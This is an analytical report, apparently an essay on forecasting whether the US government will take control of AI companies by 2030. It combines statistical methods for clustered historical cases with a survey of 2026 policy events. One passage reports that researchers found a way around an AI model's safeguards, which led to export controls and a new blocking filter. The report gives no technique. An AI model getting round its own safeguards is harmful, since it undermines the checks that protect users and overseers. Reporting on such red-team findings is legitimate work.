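Using 12.5 cases instead of 27.5 widens the 95% Wilson interval from 15–47% to 11–56%. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation.

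| Correlation within clusters of four | Effective number of cases | 95% interval around 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | 15–47% |
| 0.1 | 21.2 | 13–49% |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 12–52% |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 11–56% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 8–64% |

The value of 0.4 is an assumption. Dreyhaupt and colleagues warn that researchers can't estimate the correlation reliably from a few clusters, and the history of technology provides only a few.

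Uneven cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, which describes a stroke study, accounts for this by replacing m in the formula with m(cv² + 1), where m is the average cluster size and cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by m. Suppose 28 technologies include 10 from one world war and three from each of six other origins. The average is still four, but cv² is 0.375, so the effective sample size at a correlation of 0.4 is 28/2.8 = 10, compared with 12.7 for equal clusters.

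### Leaving out one origin at a time

A researcher can check how much a rate depends on one cluster by removing that cluster and recalculating. The next table shows the results for the ten example technologies, grouped by where they came from or what led the state to act.

| Origin left out | Technologies removed | State owned | State directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 60% |
| Second World War | Nuclear energy, synthetic rubber, aircraft, electronic computing | 17% | 33% |
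| Cold War space programmes | Satellite communications, GPS | 25% | 63% |
| AT&T | Telephony, semiconductors | 38% | 63% |
| University research in the 1970s | Recombinant DNA, public-key cryptography | 38% | 75% |

Removing any single technology changes the direction rate by less than 7 points, but removing the Second World War cases cuts it by 27 points. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) advises analysts to worry whenever a few clusters have this much influence on an estimate.

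The recalculated rates also give a standard error, which measures how far chance typically shifts the result. With G clusters, the formula is

√[(G − 1)/G × sum of (rate without the cluster − full rate)²]

For direction, the standard error is √[3/4 × (0.267² + 0.025² + 0.025² + 0.15²)] ≈ 0.27, or 27 points. It would be 16 points if the ten cases were independent, so they carry about as much information as four independent cases. For ownership, the standard error is about 15 points whether or not we treat the cases as independent. The state directed all four wartime technologies but owned only two of them, so wartime origin is much more informative about direction than about ownership. Cases that share this history are therefore nearly redundant as evidence about direction but nearly independent as evidence about ownership.

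Four clusters are too few for a precise answer. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes a common adjustment for small numbers of clusters. With four, it multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. With this adjustment, the interval for direction is 60% plus or minus 85 points, which includes every possible rate.

### The workshop's weighting tool

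*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that the regression tool behind the workshop's 59% figure (90% interval 21% to 88%) used flat priors. A simple linear regression assumes that whatever the features fail to explain is independent from one innovation to the next. None of the tool's five features records which war, agency or statute an innovation came from. If the atomic bomb and the computer were both government-led because of the same war, the regression still treats them as separate evidence.

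Including each innovation once, with a yes or no for each class, would avoid double counting but leave little evidence about how the classes combine. The prediction for AI adds together the effects of all five classes, yet at most seven of the 35 innovations belong to more than one, if the smallest counts that fit the published rates are right. Every innovation in the data also belongs to at least one class, so there is no baseline for how often the government leads when an innovation belongs to none.

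Flat priors make it harder to account for shared history. They treat every possible effect as equally plausible in advance, even an absurd increase of 300 percentage points, so they don't shrink estimates towards zero when a small dataset contains chance patterns. This tends to widen the interval, which is appropriate, but it doesn't correct for related cases.

With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.4, the tool's interval would be about √2.2 ≈ 1.5 times as wide. The interval already spans 67 percentage points, so it would then cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. This calculation is rough because the right correction also depends on whether related innovations belong to the same classes.

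Adding a feature for wartime development would probably have solved only part of the problem. MacKinnon and colleagues show that a separate term for each cluster removes all the correlation only if the shared cause affects every case in the cluster equally. The war affected synthetic rubber and computing differently. Synthetic rubber replaced a lost import, while in computing the army commissioned a machine to calculate artillery tables.

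### Merging, weighting and resampling

One remedy is to merge related cases. Merging the four wartime technologies into one case leaves seven cases and lowers the direction rate from 60% to 3 in 7, or 43%. For ownership, the merged case has to score one half, because the state owned only two of the four. That score hides the fact that one government made different ownership choices during the same war. Merging also assumes a correlation of 1 between the four cases, which is clearly too high for ownership.

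Weighting keeps the cases separate but gives each one less influence if it belongs to a large cluster. If each of the four origins has the same total weight, the rates are 25% for ownership and 50% for direction. The drawback is that two university inventions then count as much as the whole wartime mobilization. A milder version divides each case's weight by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in its cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.4, the rates are 27% for ownership and 53% for direction.

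Resampling leaves the rate unchanged and estimates its uncertainty. A computer draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. With four origins, there are only 35 different combinations to draw, and nearly a third of the draws contain no technology from the Second World War. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) proposes versions for regressions that were much more reliable in simulations with few or uneven clusters, but even a better method can't show what a fifth origin would have looked like.

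Anthropologists have tried to avoid the problem by choosing unrelated cases. Their Standard Cross-Cultural Sample contains 186 cultures and leaves out closely related ones. Claessens and colleagues note that some links between the cultures remain and that the smaller sample makes real patterns harder to detect. A technology researcher who allowed only one case per war or agency would have far fewer than 186 cases.

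All these remedies require deciding which cases are related, and the ten technologies could reasonably be grouped in more than one way. The government took control of the telephone system during the First World War, so telephony could join the wartime technologies in a cluster covering both world wars. Leaving out that larger cluster would lower the direction rate to 20%, compared with 33% when leaving out only the original wartime group. GPS shares the Cold War with satellite communications, but it shares a military sponsor with ENIAC. Statisticians have methods for cases that belong to two sets of clusters, but ten technologies are too few to use them with any confidence.

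MacKinnon and colleagues say the choice of clusters is often controversial. Groups that are too narrow make the results look more certain than they are, while overly broad ones can make the intervals needlessly wide. One cautious rule is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error. As with splits and thresholds, the researcher should choose the groups before coding the outcomes.

### When a shared cause is useful evidence

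Correcting for a shared cause can also give too little weight to the evidence a forecaster most needs. If rivalry between great powers led the American government to take charge of nuclear energy and computing, and AI is developing amid a similar rivalry, those cases may be the best evidence available. The forecaster wants to know how often states take control under that kind of pressure, so an average that gives equal weight to quieter periods could be misleading.

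Oil prices jumped after the Arab embargo of 1973, and in Mahdavi's model the chance of nationalization rose in all 29 countries that had not yet nationalized, including Qatar, where it went from 35% to 62%. The takeovers that followed were not independent, because the same price shock made all of them more likely. But an oil company in 1974 would still have been foolish to dismiss them, since it faced the same shock.

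*Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) uses the term "spurious diffusion" for cases like this, in which governments respond separately to the same pressure. In real diffusion, one government's choice influences another's. The two can look identical in a dataset, but they have different implications for a forecast. If a common pressure explains the pattern, the forecaster should check whether AI is under that pressure. If governments were copying one another, the forecaster should check whether there is a recent takeover to copy. Braun and Gilardi note that studies commonly find both.

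The argument for using a shared cause is sound, but it doesn't make the cases independent. The 15.5 wartime innovations in the 28% analysis come from only three conflicts. If we treat each conflict as a cluster of about five innovations with a correlation of 0.4 within it, they carry as much information as about six independent cases. This widens the interval around the wartime rate of 35% from 16–59% to 10–71%. Many technologies from one war can show in detail what the government did then, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the next rivalry.

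The forecaster also has to identify which part of the shared history mattered. The Second World War brought emergency powers, rationing and a huge increase in public spending, as well as rivalry. If those wartime measures explain why the state directed all four wartime technologies, rivalry without war may not have the same effect. During the Cold War, for example, Congress gave satellite communications to a private company, while the military built and kept GPS.

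## How does the base rate carry over to AI companies in 2026?

The 28% and 59% rates describe who builds an important technology. Private companies have already built today's leading AI models, so a forecast of whether the US government will take over those companies has to start from a different rate. It also needs a time limit and a way to account for the features that set AI apart.

### Matching the outcome and the time horizon

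Suppose we want to forecast whether, by the end of 2030, the US government will acquire majority ownership of the companies that build America's leading AI models. The matching base rate is how often governments took over private industries, per year of private ownership.

Nobody appears to have published that rate for American technologies, so the example assumes a deliberately high 0.5% a year. If a search of the Defense Department's 1991 list found no takeovers, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.6% a year. At the assumed rate, the probability of a takeover in the four years to the end of 2030 is 1 − exp(−0.005 × 4) ≈ 2%.

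The right base rate depends on how the question is worded. A takeover of one company is more likely than a takeover of the whole industry, so a rate per technology would be too low for a question about "any AI company". Temporary control is also more common than lasting ownership. The year the government ran the telephone companies would count towards a rate of temporary control, but not towards the rate in this example.

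### What the US government did in 2026

The government's dispute with Anthropic became public in February. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude for classified work but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recounts that the Pentagon threatened to change the company's terms of service using the Defense Production Act, a law passed during the Korean War to let the government direct industry. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

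The US government made two supply chain risk designations against Anthropic, under different statutes, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). A California judge blocked one in March and called it "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon bar Claude from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By then the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

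On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. This is also a reference-class argument, but we can't calculate a rate from three reversals without knowing how often the court refused such requests.

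Under the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

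Critics doubt that developers are free to refuse. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* calls the scheme mandatory licensing in practice, though it welcomes the cut from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes a similar view of the detailed framework, which officials reportedly finished in early August but did not publish. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, asked the president to release it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to do so.

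On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the controls required the company to block foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. *Anthropic's AI models are back online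 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US government had used export controls in this way, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI was also affected that month. On June 26 it confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

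Public ownership has also been proposed. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI companies, Lichtenberg reported. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company hand over 5% of its equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50% of the large AI companies.

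Six companies signed an accord with the White House on September 29. In October the president put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Task force officials met the six signatories in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

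The table codes each action by the three features that the codebook separates.

| Action | Ownership | Power to start and stop | Access to the model | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations | No change | None over development | Pentagon gives up its own access | Courts split; rehearing request pending on November 20 |
| Defense Production Act threat | No change | None over development | Would have widened military use | Not carried out |
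| June order | No change | None in law | Early government access if the developer agrees | Framework finished but unpublished |
| Export controls | No change | Over distribution, not training | Closed to foreign nationals, then to everyone | Lifted June 30 |
| Equity proposals | 5% or 50% | Depends on voting rights | No change | No known transfer of shares |
| September accord | No change | None | Outside auditors, whom the companies hire | Auditors due by December 31 |

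### Does any of this count as state control?

By the thresholds used for the ten example technologies, the American government restricts advanced AI but does not own or direct it. The export controls lasted only 18 days, short of the one-year minimum, but the codebook records the powers a state holds in law, and the government can still impose such controls. Public-key cryptography received the same coding because of export licensing, so AI's legal position at the end of 2026 resembles that of cryptography more than that of nuclear energy.

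Published definitions give different answers.

| Definition | What it requires | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization in the strict sense | Private firms pass into state ownership | No |
| The 28% analysis | Government makes at least half of the important decisions just before the technology succeeds | No |
| The workshop's USG-led project | Government decides when development starts and stops, and acquires the model | No |
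| R Street Institute's "soft" nationalization | Equity stakes or shared profits | Not yet |
| Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization | Growing control without full ownership | Yes, in its early stages |
| Grogan's government control | Government authority over national security uses | Probably |

The workshop's definition may be closer to being met than the table suggests. The June order offers temporary access instead of a copy, and the export controls let officials stop distribution but not training. Congress could grant the power to obtain a copy and the power to stop training in one statute, without buying a share in any company.

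The equity proposals would give the government less control than their size suggests. A 5% stake would give it a smaller voice than it had in Comsat, a private company where the president appointed a fifth of the directors. Even Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake falls just short of a majority, though a shareholder that large could block most decisions if its shares carried votes. Neither stake would meet the workshop's definition unless it also gave the government power over training and a copy of the model.

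The Pentagon's dispute is harder to classify. Expropriation researchers count coerced changes to contracts, which the Pentagon threatened. But their data cover foreign investors, and the threat failed. The Pentagon also cut off the supplier, which is a strange form of control because it lost access to a model it had been using. The episode could still count for Grogan, because it concerned who decides how armed forces may use AI.

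Whether AI already counts as licensed depends on whether a coder records law or practice. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects to see their models early, and companies that expect trouble if they refuse may behave as if they needed a licence. A coder should record this informal expectation separately, because a change of officials can end it much more easily than it can end a statute.

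### Which features of AI should change the estimate?

Many writers stress that private firms, not the state, already lead AI development. This matters a great deal if a forecaster starts from the share of technologies that governments built, which includes the atomic bomb. It requires no adjustment to a rate of government takeovers, because every industry in that count was already private. AI's military value requires no adjustment either if the count covers only strategic technologies. A feature of AI should change the estimate only if it was more or less common among the industries that governments took over than among those they left private.

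Plentiful private capital probably lowers the chance of a government takeover. Governments have less reason to pay for what investors will fund, and buying the leading companies would be extremely expensive. According to the Cairo Review, a takeover would also raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that officials could not settle quickly.

But private funding may not last. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a model costs $1 billion today, its successor in three years would cost $8 billion to $43 billion. In jhallard's scenario, a fight with the government frightens a company's investors until officials have to guarantee its computing contracts, and the officials demand board seats in return. Private funding is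 therefore a stronger reason to doubt a takeover before 2030 than to doubt a later one.

Another obstacle to nationalization is that staff can leave. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that much of the knowledge needed to build leading models is unwritten and held by a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. A government could force a company to hand over a model, but better ones would be available elsewhere within about three months. To show how hard it is to assemble a successful team, jhallard cites Meta, which hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up.

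This argument is plausible, but it rests on a thought experiment and a few anecdotes. The loss of staff will deter only officials who foresee it. The argument also weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because a government could then run a company with fewer of its original employees.

Competition between AI companies gives officials an easier option than a takeover. When the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, it turned to other suppliers. The American government had no comparable alternative for natural rubber in 1942, so it paid for a synthetic rubber industry. Officials would lose the option of switching suppliers if one AI company pulled far ahead.

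An AI company's model weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, are also easy to copy because they are a computer file. A government could demand a copy without taking over the company. This makes a takeover less necessary, but the workshop's test easier to meet.

Copying also limits what a government would gain from ownership. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. A government that nationalized the American companies would control the best models but not the ones close behind. The hardware is much easier to control because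 the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, which makes AI more like nuclear technology than cryptography in this respect.

Rivalry with China is the strongest of the claimed similarities. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the US government towards a takeover: a Chinese breakthrough, a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, and military dependence on commercial models. Cost is a weaker similarity as long as private investors can cover it.

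### Arguments from precedent for and against public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. They cite America's national laboratories, which they credit with major innovations in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and suggest running data centres like public water or electricity utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

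These precedents show that a public laboratory can do important work, but not that a government can convert a private company into one and keep its staff. The organizations that formed NASA, for example, were not private companies. Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and accept that some researchers would leave, but jhallard expects such departures to ruin a nationalized company.

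Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues the opposite. He finds that, in the history of communications technology, government ownership and central control harmed competition, innovation and free speech. Supporters of public ownership could point to GPS and the internet's early networks, which both began as military projects. Each side can find examples that support it because nobody in this debate has drawn examples from a fixed list.

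The Cairo Review considers the defence industry the most likely precedent. Defence companies stay private, but they depend on the government, hold security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis. This precedent supports a low forecast for government ownership of AI companies, but not for government control of them.

### From evidence to a probability

Odds make it easier to combine these adjustments. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 1 to 49. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

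Likelihood ratio = share of takeovers with the feature ÷ share of comparable periods without a takeover that had the feature

A ratio above 1 raises the probability and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The example uses three.

| Evidence | With a takeover | Without a takeover | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between great powers | 70% | 51% | 1.4 |
| Open conflict between the government and a leading firm | 50% | 10% | 5 |
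| Ample private capital, mobile staff and competing suppliers | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The figures for rivalry come from the 28% analysis, in which 5.37 of the 7.7 government-controlled innovations date from the world wars or the Cold War, compared with 10.13 of the 19.8 others. These figures cover who built a technology rather than whether it was taken over, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The other two rows are assumptions. The table leaves out talk of equity stakes because its ratio is close to 1 if Thierer is right that every major technology attracts calls for political control.

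The new odds are

1/49 × 1.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 3.5/49 = 1/14

which is a probability of 1 in 15, or about 7%. The conflict ratio matters most. If it were 2 instead of 5, the result would be about 3%, and if it were 10, the result would be 12.5%. The starting rate matters about as much, since a rate of 0.1% a year would bring the forecast down to 1.4%.

Starting with the rate for the wrong outcome would distort the forecast far more. A forecaster who began with the 53% rate for who builds American innovations and applied the same three ratios would get 80%.

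Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a takeover happened. They probably aren't, because rivalry with China is one reason the Pentagon cares so much about the terms for using Claude. If the conflict already reflects the full effect of rivalry, the forecaster should drop the 1.4 ratio, which lowers the result to 5%. The third row uses one ratio for three features because they are also not independent, since the same boom attracts investors, researchers and competitors. Separate ratios of 0.5 for each feature would have cut the odds to an eighth.

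### Current forecasts

Few published forecasts address the question directly, apart from the workshop's forecasts of 34% for a government-led project and 4% for nationalization partway through one. The forecasts below predate the events of 2026. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) had only three forecasters in October 2025, so its figures are little more than individual opinions.

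| Forecast | Probability | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 75% | October 2025 | 3 (thin) |
| "Soft nationalization" of xAI before 2030 | 25% | October 2025 | 3 (thin) |
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | October 2025 | Apparently 139 |

The 20% forecast is the most useful for comparison with the worked example because it has many more forecasters than the other Metaculus figures. Spread evenly from October 2025 to the end of 2028, it implies a rate of about 7% a year, 14 times the 0.5% assumed above. Part of the gap comes from the question's wording, because control of one company or project is easier to achieve than ownership of the industry, and temporary control might count. The rest suggests that these forecasters saw AI as much more likely to come under government control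 than a typical strategic technology.

The conflict with Anthropic should raise the 20% forecast, but by less than the same ratio of 5 would. That ratio compares AI with ordinary periods in the history of technology, when such conflicts were rare. People forecasting AI in 2025 had reason to expect a clash of some kind whether or not a takeover followed. If they thought a clash was 80% likely with a takeover and 40% likely without one, the ratio would be 2, and the forecast would rise from 20% to 33%, compared with 56% using a ratio of 5.
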